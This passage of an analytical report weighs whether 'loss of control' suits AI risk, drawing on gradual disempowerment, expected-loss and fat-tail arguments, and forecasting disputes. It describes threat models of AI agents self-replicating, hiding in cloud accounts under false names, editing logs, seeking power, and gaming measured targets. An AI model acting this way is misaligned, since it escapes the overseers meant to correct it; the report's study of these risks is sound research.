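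Some of Apollo's advice would help. Stix and colleagues tell policymakers to look for failures that could spread through connected systems, and to weigh the risks of reduced human oversight before they grant a system more permissions. A ministry that did this before cutting its checks from every claim to one in a hundred might have decided against it. The rule about granting only the permissions a task requires is less useful, because a system whose task is deciding claims needs permission to decide them.

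The chain fails at the warning sign, because all seven indicators that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose concern the behaviour of a model. They distinguish losing control *of* AI, where a system gets past its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, where people gradually cede their agency. The second describes the ministry fairly well, but the indicators would not necessarily detect it. Their closest example is a system for distributing humanitarian aid that optimises for fast delivery and neglects people who are hard to reach. An auditor could discover this by comparing who needed aid with who received it. The same audit would find nothing at the ministry if its systems are assessing every claim exactly as officials instructed, as they may be.

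Without a warning sign, policymakers have nothing to set a threshold on. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say when people lost control, but they leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. Their $1.4 billion threshold wouldn't help either, since the systems may save the ministry money every year until someone tries to change the rules. The proposal for international escalation includes a check for patterns of related events, but it still has to start from an incident.

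It's also unclear who would be responsible, because the treasury is accountable for its forecasts and the courts for their appeals, but nobody is accountable for how the two have come to depend on each other.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* counts gradual disempowerment as an "accidental" loss of control and recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs prepared in advance, like trading halts in a stock market. The reasoning is that accidental losses stop once somebody breaks the links between the systems. But traders can wait until a market reopens, whereas several million of the ministry's claimants need their money by Friday. The paper also leaves detection out of its scope, so it doesn't specify what would trip the breaker.

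Better indicators would fix part of this, but they would have to measure the ministry as well as its software. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* points in this direction, because its case studies concern people losing control of a larger control system in which AI is one component. The following measures are only suggestions and don't come from the literature. An auditor could give officials a random sample of claims without the system's answers and count how many officials can still apply the rules. Once a year, she could have the ministry make a small policy change in a test copy of its systems and time it. She could also find out how many weeks the ministry could pay people by hand.

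The ministry could then set a threshold of 90 days. If the trial change took longer, the ministry would have to stop automating until it had brought the time down. The 90-day figure is arbitrary, but so is the $1.4 billion figure. The ministry's most senior civil servant would be responsible, and the ministry would respond by hiring and training people rather than switching anything off.

The AI Futures Project's question about incentives is useful here. The civil servant would have to pay for staff who seem to have little to do, years before anything went wrong, and the benefit would go to her successors. Her easiest option would be to raise the limit to 120 days. Better indicators can repair the warning sign and make a threshold possible, but they can't give anyone a reason to act on it. The plan therefore needs somebody with different interests, perhaps a national audit office with the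 power to block the next contract.

### Dubber and Lazar's objection

Some researchers who take loss of control seriously think most accounts of it are useless to planners. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complain that AI safety researchers describe the risk in vague, largely theoretical terms, showing that a catastrophe is conceivable but not how a misaligned system would cause large-scale damage. They argue that a government that hears only this might reasonably wait for clearer evidence. They make the same complaint about gradual disempowerment, so their argument doesn't favor critics who would rather talk about slow failures.

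Apollo's count partly supports them, since 28 of its 40 scenarios failed the concreteness test. But the complaint is about vagueness, and Dubber and Lazar respond to it by writing their own scenario. A state orders a military AI agent to disrupt another country's elections. The agent finds the electoral commission's network, breaks in and locates the server with the voter rolls. It learns from stolen documents that the commission prints the rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the server and its backups eight days before. Based on the wider threat, Dubber and Lazar advise governments not to pass such agents to proxy groups, and advise the operators of water and power systems to separate their networks and keep manual controls and paper records.

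Oddly, the agent in the election story does what its sponsor asked, so nobody loses control. The loss of control comes later in the paper, where Dubber and Lazar argue that such an agent might copy itself across the world's networks, either because its makers designed it to or because copying served its goals, and that defenders might never find every copy. This part is much less specific than the attack on the voter rolls. The moment when control is lost may be hard to describe, even for authors trying to be concrete.

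They also note that much of their advice is old, and that operators have often ignored it because of the cost or because they trusted their existing defences. People can learn what to do from a good scenario and may still lack the money to do it.

### Detail and probability

The other objection is that a vivid story may persuade people for the wrong reason. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. The combination can't be more likely, because every case of it is also a case of the single event.

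Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that an agent at some company opens an unapproved cloud account next year. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it uses a false company name. If it does that too, there is a 40% chance that it copies itself onto the servers, and then a 50% chance that it edits the logs. The chance of the full story is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 1%. That is a tenth of the chance that an agent opens an account at all, yet a reader may well find the full story more believable because each detail helps to explain the others.

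Kokotajlo conceded to jasmi.news that a scenario becomes less likely with each added claim, and that *AI 2027* is extremely unlikely to happen exactly as written. He still thinks readers can learn from it, because he expects the real future to resemble it in broad outline. He proposes writing more scenarios so that people see many possible futures instead of just one.

A further reply, which these sources don't spell out, is that a policy seldom needs the whole story to come true. *AI 2027* has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo says this was a best guess, and few policies for AI would depend on it. In the numerical example, a rule that a person must approve every new cloud account is relevant to the full 10%. A rule that cloud providers must check for false company names is relevant to only half of that, and a team trained to hunt for hidden copies is relevant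 to even less. So the objection has more force against elaborate emergency plans than against simple precautions early in the chain. A government could still want the hunting team if the harm from hidden copies were great enough, but it should use the smaller number in deciding.

The AI Futures Project admits that anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of its method. It cites the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. This matters for the phrase "loss of control" because an agent that escapes in a weekend is much easier to imagine than twenty years of budget cuts in a ministry. Writing many scenarios helps only if they differ in how control is lost. A government that wrote ten scenarios about escaping agents would probably feel well prepared without having considered a gradual loss.

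## The reply that the worst outcomes carry most of the stakes

A government that planned only for escaping AI agents might still have its priorities right if an escaped agent could kill everyone and an over-automated ministry could not. Defenders who think takeover is less likely than a slow failure may therefore still want a name that brings takeover to mind. The people cited below argue about how much attention the risk deserves, and this report extends their argument to the choice of a name.

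### Probability times loss

The standard way to compare such risks is to multiply the probability of each outcome by the loss it would bring, then add up the results:

Expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + … + (pₙ × Lₙ)

The expected loss from an outcome is its probability, p, multiplied by the loss, L. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 20% chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people and a 1% chance of killing all eight billion. The accident adds 0.20 × 100,000, or 20,000 expected deaths. Extinction adds 0.01 × 8,000,000,000, or 80 million. Extinction is twenty times less likely than the accident but accounts for more than 99.9% of the total, and its probability would have to fall to one in 400,000 before the two contributed equally. The total is an average over everything that might happen, not a prediction of how many people will die, and almost all of it comes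 from the tail, the least likely and most severe part of the range.

Beth Barnes runs METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She made roughly this argument in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. She said the stakes are very high even for someone who cares only about people alive today, and gave a 1% chance of takeover as an example. She expected most of the world to agree that having the benefits of AI sooner isn't worth "a whole-number percent risk of completely destroying human civilisation". She compares takeover with a delay but not with slower failures, so her argument supports caution about AI without ranking one kind of lost control above another.

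The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* repeated her argument in an article about the European Commission, which had hired METR to help its regulators spot signs of AI models evading human oversight. The article begins with Skynet and carries a photograph of the Terminator's skull. Readers would see how bad the outcome would be, but they would also get the picture that critics of the phrase complain about.

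The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 described a similar view without endorsing it. It said that some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it is likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. Uuk and colleagues used the same reasoning when they chose to study power-seeking AI because of its severity.

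### Losses that leave nobody to learn

A separate argument, based on irreversibility, doesn't depend on the number of deaths. Investigators look for the cause of an air crash and manufacturers change the design, but no one would be left to do either after human extinction.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that irreversibility remains poorly defined, because time runs one way and so any loss is in a sense irreversible. The 100,000 deaths in the hypothetical accident would be irreversible in this sense too. But the survivors could still change how they use AI, and economists can calculate the value of being able to choose again.

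They call it option value, or quasi-option value, and trace it partly to Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the simplest version. A planner must choose whether to build on a piece of land now or decide later. Building is irreversible, and nobody yet knows what the land will be worth in its natural state, but the planner will find out before the second decision.

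Say that the developed land will be worth 10 in the second period, and the untouched land will turn out to be worth either 18 or nothing, with equal chances. (These numbers are invented.) The untouched land is worth 9 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages would build. A planner who waits can keep the land wild if it proves to be worth 18 and build if it proves to be worth nothing. That comes to 14 on average, half of 18 plus half of 10. The option value is the difference between 14 and 10:

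Option value = E[max(wild, built)] − max(E[wild], E[built]) = 14 − 10 = 4

E means the average over the possible outcomes, and max means the larger of two values. The result can be zero but never negative, because the planner can act on anything useful they learn and is no worse off if they learn nothing. In this example the planner should build at once only if an early start brings in at least 4 more than waiting. Fisher points out that the result doesn't assume any dislike of risk.

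The AI equivalent of building on the land would be to deploy a system that nobody could stop if it turned out to be misaligned. Waiting has extra value, provided that researchers would learn more about the system in the meantime. The OECD's guidance stresses that uncertainty and irreversibility do not create this value without a chance to learn. A five-year pause in which nobody studied alignment would have no option value. The OECD also notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible. Delaying AI, for example, could mean that someone dies waiting for a drug it would have discovered.

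Option value is a good reason to avoid irreversible steps, but some of those steps are slow. Each retirement at the invented welfare ministry slightly reduced its ability to reverse its decisions, without any AI system having to seize anything.

### Weitzman, Nordhaus and the fat tail

Expected loss is easy to calculate from known probabilities, but in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) asks what happens when nobody really knows them. He distinguishes thin-tailed distributions from fat-tailed ones. In a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, probability falls so quickly as events get more extreme that a planner can ignore the most extreme ones. Those events may matter a great deal in a fat-tailed distribution, where probability falls more slowly than exponentially.

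Weitzman's main point is that uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary gives the forecast a fatter tail. Suppose temperature changes follow a bell curve, but scientists have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. A small sample will contain few extreme events or none, so the scientists can't rule out that the curve is much wider than it looks. Once they allow for that, their best forecast is a Student's t-distribution, which has a fatter tail than a bell curve for any finite number of observations.

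He then asks how much people would give up today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. A guaranteed meal is worth far more to someone who will be starving than to someone who will be rich. As the imagined disaster gets worse, the value of the guaranteed meal grows faster than the disaster's probability shrinks, so the amount people should be willing to give up has no upper limit. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

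A finance ministry can't use an infinite answer, so Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone dies, and linked it to how highly a society values its own survival. The answer is then finite, but it depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. In one of his examples, society values its survival at a thousand times a year's consumption, about ten times his rough figure for a single person's life. The example also assumes a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. People should then be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it.

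William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, thought that the theorem was valid but that it seldom applies. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives the example of a city deciding how far from a geological fault people may build. If the city plans for the worst earthquake in a century, the answer might be 100 metres. When it adds rarer earthquakes, the distance might barely change, or it might rise for a while and then settle. Under the dismal theorem, the distance would keep rising, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and the city would never find a best policy.

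Nordhaus argues that this happens only if the tail is very fat and people are very averse to risk. In his simplified version, k measures how thin the tail is, α measures the aversion, and the problem arises only when α is at least k + 1. He looked at falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, including falls caused by wars and revolutions, and at a second set of economic disasters. His estimates of k ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. If k is 3, α must be at least 4, which he considers higher than the aversion economists normally observe. This is decent evidence about economic collapse but weaker evidence about extinction, since no country in the data died out.

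Neither economist was writing about AI, although Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other nightmare scenarios and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". Weitzman felt that climate change was more worrying than the other scenarios he listed, but he admitted that this might be little more than intuition.

The argument about takeover doesn't need the dismal theorem. At most eight billion living people can die, so the expected number of deaths is finite, as it is for most earthquakes. That limit disappears if the calculation also includes everyone who might ever be born. Weitzman's more useful lesson is that a planner shouldn't treat a probability as zero just because it is small and imprecise.

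### The same outcome by a slower route

Even if extinction accounts for nearly all the expected loss, sudden takeover may not. Suppose the 1% chance of eight billion deaths is made up of 0.3% from a sudden takeover and 0.7% from a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over the economy and the state until they can no longer make the systems keep them alive. The sudden route then accounts for 24 million expected deaths and the gradual route for 56 million. Anyone who cares only about the worst outcomes should worry more than twice as much about the gradual route, and should presumably want a name that evokes it.

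The numbers are invented, and the true split could easily go the other way. But severity alone can't determine the split, because both routes lead to the same outcome. A terrorist who killed everyone with an AI-designed pathogen would cause just as many deaths, and few people would call that loss of control.

Defenders therefore need a further premise about the route. They could argue that a sudden takeover gives less warning, or that people have less chance of recovering from it. Whether this changes the ranking depends on how often people would stop each process. If we treat 0.3% and 0.7% as the chances that a sudden takeover and a gradual loss begin, and people would stop one sudden takeover in ten, the sudden route leaves a 0.27% chance of extinction. If they would stop three gradual losses in four, the gradual route leaves 0.175%, and the sudden route is the larger danger. If they would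 stop only half, the gradual route leaves 0.35% and is the larger danger. The ranking changes when people can stop about 61% of gradual losses, and nobody knows whether the real proportion is higher or lower.

A defender also has to avoid counting recovery twice. In the first version of the example, the percentages covered only cases that ended in eight billion deaths, so they already excluded every case in which people recovered. Any expert's estimate of the chance of extinction also excludes those cases.

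Weitzman thinks a slow climate catastrophe offers somewhat more chance to learn and correct course, but the climate responds to emissions with a lag of centuries, so the damage may be unavoidable before people feel most of it. The comparison may not carry over to AI, which has no carbon cycle. Still, the ministry's history has some of both features. Officials had twenty years to restore the checks, but by the time a government had a reason to want them, the people who could have carried them out had gone.

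The defender could also assume that gradual loss of control is less severe, since it might leave nobody in charge without killing anyone. This outcome would add nothing to a calculation that counts only deaths, which gives the defender a reason to rank it lower. A critic could fairly answer that deaths are the wrong thing to count if the subject is control.

How much a risk should influence policy also depends on whether anyone can reduce it. Nordhaus observes that if no policy could prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, they would be irrelevant to the choice of policy, however much they added to the expected loss. In the invented example, a programme that halved the 20% chance of an accident would save 10,000 lives on average. A programme against extinction would match it by reducing the 1% chance of extinction by one part in 8,000. Needing so small a reduction makes the tail argument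 look strong, but a well-meant programme that increased the risk by the same fraction would do as much harm as the accident programme did good, and nobody can measure a change that small in either direction.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Experts' published estimates are much further apart than that. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The article also gives 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These figures come from prominent individuals, not a survey, and only Hubinger's has a time limit. Some people took Hubinger's post for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.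 Axios replied that influential people in AI had held similar views for years.

Other specialists are far less worried. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* accepts that AI companies will eventually have to face the risk but argues that it is not pressing, because they are not close to building a system that could threaten humanity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in a passage quoted by The Irish Times, says that experts disagree about whether outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible.

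Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see disagreement on this scale as a reason for governments not to use the numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster needs similar past cases or a well-supported theory to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents by similar drivers, but human extinction by AI has no similar cases. An astronomer can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and evidence from thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory describes how technology and governments will develop. Forecasters of AI extinction therefore have only their own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

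Their main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with training and a strong record in prediction) spent months trying to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too low to distinguish from zero on the published graph.

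Track records don't settle the matter, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with an example. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event with one who does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. The second forecaster will greatly exaggerate some risks. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first one score better, because the two differ only on very rare events.

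This is a serious problem for the tail argument, because its conclusion depends on which probability of extinction is right. In the invented example, a 1% chance of extinction adds 80 million expected deaths, far more than the accident's 20,000. At one in a million, it adds only 8,000. If two forecasters gave these two figures, no realistic track record could show which one to believe.

A commenter on the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident either when they write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase it. They partly anticipated this in a footnote, where they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That seems right for a ban on publishing AI models, which would certainly disadvantage particular people. The argument is weaker against the claim that governments should study takeover,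 or have a word for it, since neither restricts anyone.

Another reply, from a doctoral researcher commenting on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, is that the probability of catastrophe matters only in relation to specific choices, so an analyst should first work out the threshold at which each choice would change. A regulator who would require the same safety test at 0.38% and at 12% doesn't have to decide which estimate is right.

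Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which treats AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, they recommend resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risks and want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. The manual controls and paper records that Dubber and Lazar recommend to water and power companies are a good example of resilience, because they would help after an attack by an AI agent, an attack by a person or a bad storm. But a defender of the tail argument can point out that resilience helps only if people survive, so it reduces the damage from nearly every disaster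 except the one that accounts for most of the expected loss.

### Small chances of enormous losses

The remaining objection is that this kind of arithmetic can justify anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely his existence, because disbelief might send them to hell for eternity. If the loss from extinction includes every person who might ever live, preventing it should be everyone's top priority at all times. Nordhaus makes a similar complaint about the mathematics behind the dismal theorem. A society that followed it would spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in ten followed by a million zeros.

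Nordhaus's remedy is to treat the loss as extremely large but not infinite. Barnes's approach of counting only people alive today has this effect. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then comes to eight expected deaths, which would justify some expense but not $10 trillion.

Her defenders could add that 1% isn't a tiny probability. Nordhaus's city planned for an earthquake with a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and that isn't considered a Pascal's wager. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that 1% is large. They worry because, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would imply drastic policies, such as spending many times more on prevention or stopping AI development. Barnes would probably not see this as an objection, because she thinks the world would accept slower progress in exchange for safety. The two sides agree on what a 1% risk would justify, so their dispute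 is about whether anyone has good grounds for believing the 1% estimate.

A remedy can carry its own risk of catastrophe. Weitzman asks how planners should weigh the worst case for the climate against the worst cases for nuclear power or engineering the atmosphere, and says he doesn't know. A government that stopped AI development to avoid a 1% chance of takeover would face the same question, since stopping could, for example, push the work into secret military laboratories with fewer safeguards. Having a person approve every cloud account that an AI agent opens carries no such danger, and would be worth the trouble if the risk were 12% and probably if it were 0.38%. Someone who wants to stop development altogether needs a probability that others can check much more.

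## The reply that gradual failures end in irreversible loss of control

A defender of the phrase might not need to know whether people are more likely to lose control suddenly or slowly. If both routes lead to a world that people can no longer steer, "loss of control" accurately describes either one, and critics who worry about budgets and retirements are describing an earlier stage of the same danger. None of the sources below sets out to defend the phrase, so this reply is also a reconstruction, but most of its parts are already in the literature.

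The reply combines three claims: slow and sudden failures reach the same end state, a slow failure becomes catastrophic only when people can no longer reverse it, and slow failure creates the conditions for sudden failure. These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true without the others. For instance, if a slow failure always needed a sudden one to complete the loss of control, it wouldn't reach the end state by itself.

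### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but they also steer them without trying to. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so companies make things people want. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the American economy, and labour's share of income has stayed around 60% for over a century. Governments need taxes from their citizens, and they need soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than their deliberate choices do, and that people overlook it because they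 have never lived without it.

AI could remove the dependence in each case. A company that has people check its AI systems' decisions will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. Employers and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, so fewer people have those skills and companies need AI more. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years might look like good news. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to oil states, which depend less on their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Automated police would be less likely to refuse orders. And once AI systems make and pass on news, songs and political ideas, an idea could keep spreading even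 if it ruined the people who believed it.

Institutions that are usually expected to keep one another in check can also weaken one another. The state regulates companies, for example, but a company can spend its profits on lobbying the state and changing public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Fixing a problem in one institution can also weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. The income would keep people fed, but they would depend on the government for it, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Giving voters more power over the government would help only if they could still make up their own minds, and by then AI systems might be producing most of what they read and watch.

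### Whether the end state is the same

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less say in what the economy and the state do. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, so it belongs with the worst takeovers. Relative disempowerment could leave people comfortable. A pensioner with a good income and no influence over her government has lost something, but few people would say she is as badly off as someone killed by machines. Kulveit and colleagues do count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. But they present absolute disempowerment as the more extreme scenario and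 don't show that relative disempowerment has to turn into it.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an earlier version of a slow failure that ends suddenly. In the first half, which he called "going out with a whimper", AI systems get better and better at whatever people can measure, while society drifts away from what people wanted. A police force's system, for example, might bring down the number of reported crimes by making crimes harder to report. In the second half, "going out with a bang", training has also produced systems that try to expand their own influence, because such tendencies spread once they exist, much as they do in nature. These tendencies can come to dominate the systems' behavior, causing a sudden breakdown.

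In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman doubted that the world would stay between the extremes for long. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to build better aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by websites that maximise clicks. If they had lost the power to undo such harms, loss of control would become nearly total. Christiano agreed that robots would take over soon after the drift, perhaps in about a year, mostly because he expected AI progress to be extremely fast by then.

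This supports the claim that both routes reach the same end state, but it is expert opinion from a comment thread and depends on the speed of progress. If progress slowed, people might spend decades as well-fed bystanders. Shulman could also imagine a lasting mixed outcome in which AI systems have taken over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stay under human control.

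### The point of no return

The claim that slow failures become catastrophic only when people can't reverse them depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) follows the usual definition of an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The claim is nearly true by definition in that sense, but it is false in the ordinary sense of "catastrophe". In a scenario Kasirzadeh invents, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 by 2040. That would be a catastrophe for the people who lost those jobs even if the economy recovered by 2060.

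A defender can accept this and keep "loss of control" for the irreversible cases. Mass unemployment and a run of wrong benefit decisions would then need other names. The position is consistent, but it concedes much of what the critics said, because a slow harm would count as a loss of control only once it was too late to do anything about it. People can worry about bankruptcy before it happens, but that is because they know roughly what a company heading for it looks like.

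It's harder to say what a ministry heading for an irreversible loss of control looks like. The invented welfare ministry's loss could still be reversible, even though its officials can't switch the systems off now without leaving several million people short of money. Suppose the ministry could pay people by hand for three weeks and would need two years to train enough officials to take the work back. It could leave the systems running while it trained them, then take over one benefit at a time. The loss becomes irreversible only if something prevents the ministry from doing this.

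The links between institutions could do that. The treasury's systems advise against the expense, the software company lobbies against it, and voters hear about it mainly from AI-written news that portrays it as a waste. Any one of these institutions could probably recover if the others were healthy, but perhaps none of them can if they have all declined together. This is the most persuasive part of the case for irreversibility, and it doesn't require any single step to be irreversible.

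Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so trouble in one region spreads quickly to the rest, as COVID-19 did. That is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, and the pandemic is an odd example because societies largely recovered from it. Kulveit and colleagues have a better answer. They argue that even the most brutal past institutions relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs, whereas institutions that ran on AI could survive without meeting those needs.

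Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both accounts leave out the people who would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he complains that they include only feedback that makes the risk worse. Real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise, he says, and they act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. If customers believe their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who expect AI to replace them could force a change of policy years before AI could actually do so. Jedlička therefore expects that some paths would branch or reverse. But he thinks the conflict over AI's expected arrival could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

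His complaint is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance. They argue that companies and states that hold out would lose to those that don't, and that governments with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down. But these arguments apply to a late stage. While employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers, a strike or a mutiny works as well as it ever did. So a lot depends on whether people resist before they lose the means to do so. The wage model is discouraging on this point, because if wages rise before they collapse, people will have the least reason to strike when a strike would be most effective.

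### A slow build-up and a sudden trigger

The literature most explicitly supports the claim that slow failure makes sudden failure more likely. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" risk, in which a single abrupt event destroys humanity or permanently cripples it, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions leave society too weak to survive a shock it might otherwise have withstood.

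Her 2040 scenario shows how the disruptions combine. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and job losses have destabilised the economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. People who no longer trust the news or each other riot instead of cooperating, and governments busy with crises at home can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars. The same attack might have caused only a few terrible weeks of disruption in a healthier society.

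Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research offer a more general model. It starts when their advice on restricting AI systems stops working because competition pushes companies and governments to give more capable systems more sensitive work and wider access. Eventually society reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if something sets it off, or could acquire both without further help. People may bring this about by misjudging the risk or accepting it to get a more useful system, or AI systems may do so by getting round their restrictions and acquiring resources that nobody meant them to have.

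Stix and colleagues compare this state, in which nothing has to have gone wrong yet, to sitting on a powder keg, with a malfunction as the spark. The malfunction may be misalignment or a fault in a system whose goals are fine, and they call the second kind a "pure malfunction". One example they give is a string of characters that two early language models had hardly ever used. When users asked what it referred to, the reply explained the word "distribute" instead. That was harmless in a chatbot, but an equally unexpected fault in a system that ran a power grid might not be. Since nobody can list such faults in advance, the danger would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

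After that, the spark may never come, it may set off a loss of control at once, or the loss may be "suspended", either because the safeguards are holding or because a system is still gathering resources. People may not know which of these is the reason for the suspension. Every time a system gets a new ability, task or permission, the same three outcomes become possible again. Stix and colleagues therefore call every deployment "a roll of the dice" and think that most paths eventually lead to a loss of control. If society can't avoid the state of vulnerability, they want it to keep the loss suspended indefinitely through testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can do and emergency plans.

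The comparison with dice makes this sound more certain than it is. If each change to a system carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 changes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it approaches certainty as the changes continue. But if safeguards improve so fast that each change is half as risky as the one before, the total risk can never exceed 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, or 2%, however many changes there are. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, so their model explains how a slow build-up could end in a sudden loss but doesn't show that it probably will. They rely heavily on the point that nobody could prove in advance that a system will never malfunction, which is a good reason for caution but isn't evidence that the system will malfunction.

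The two accounts also differ about the sudden event. In Apollo's model, an AI system goes wrong. Kasirzadeh doesn't say who orchestrates the attack on the power grids, and it could be a criminal gang whose AI tools do just what the gang wants. Slow failure would still have made the sudden collapse possible, but the collapse wouldn't necessarily involve a loss of control over any AI.

### When every system works as intended

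Stix and colleagues consider a loss of control implausible unless something malfunctions. Kulveit and colleagues in effect disagree, because in their account people can lose influence even while each AI system does what its owner asked. They write that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* similarly argues that, in engineered systems, each AI may operate exactly as it was trained and still contribute to a hazard.

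An invented example shows how this could happen. Two insurers each earn 10 while both have staff check their AI systems' decisions. If only one drops the checks, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both drop them, each earns 8. Each company asks its own AI system for advice. The honest answer is to drop the checks, because a company that does so earns 14 instead of 10 if its rival keeps them, and 8 instead of 4 if its rival drops them too. Both companies follow the advice. Each now earns 8 instead of 10, and neither has staff who understand the decisions.

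In a 2019 comment, Shulman instead expected people with fairly well aligned AI to use it to reverse the damage. For example, the insurers' systems could point out that both companies would be better off keeping the checks, then draft a contract and monitor whether each side kept to it. In the same thread, the researcher Wei Dai listed dangers he thought Christiano's story left out, such as AI-powered propaganda that drives everyone effectively insane. Christiano considered this separate from the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, but added that solving that problem might give people AI systems that could help with the others.

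The two sides partly agree. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with the pace of competition, which only an aligned system could do, but they doubt that such help would be enough. An aligned system serves whoever it is aligned with, and the insurers want profits as well as a contract. The dispute is therefore about whether aligned AI would increase people's ability to cooperate faster than it increased the profit from competing. Two insurers with a good contract could probably cooperate, but it would be much harder for 190 governments, some of which would gain by cheating.

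If Kulveit and colleagues are right, "misalignment", as a property of an AI system, would be the wrong word for the insurers' problem, since both systems are aligned with their owners. "Loss of control" would still fit, so defenders could fairly say that their phrase is better here than the more technical one. But they would then be using it for more than misalignment risk, and a regulator would need to know that a company can pass every alignment test and still contribute to the loss of control.

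### When a few people stay in charge

Gradual failure could also leave some people in control. A president with an obedient AI police force, or the owners of three companies that do most of the world's work, might have far more power than anyone has today. This wouldn't count as loss of control under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because somebody would still control the AI, even though everyone else would have lost their say. Chin and colleagues can describe this more easily, because they ask who has lost control in each case.

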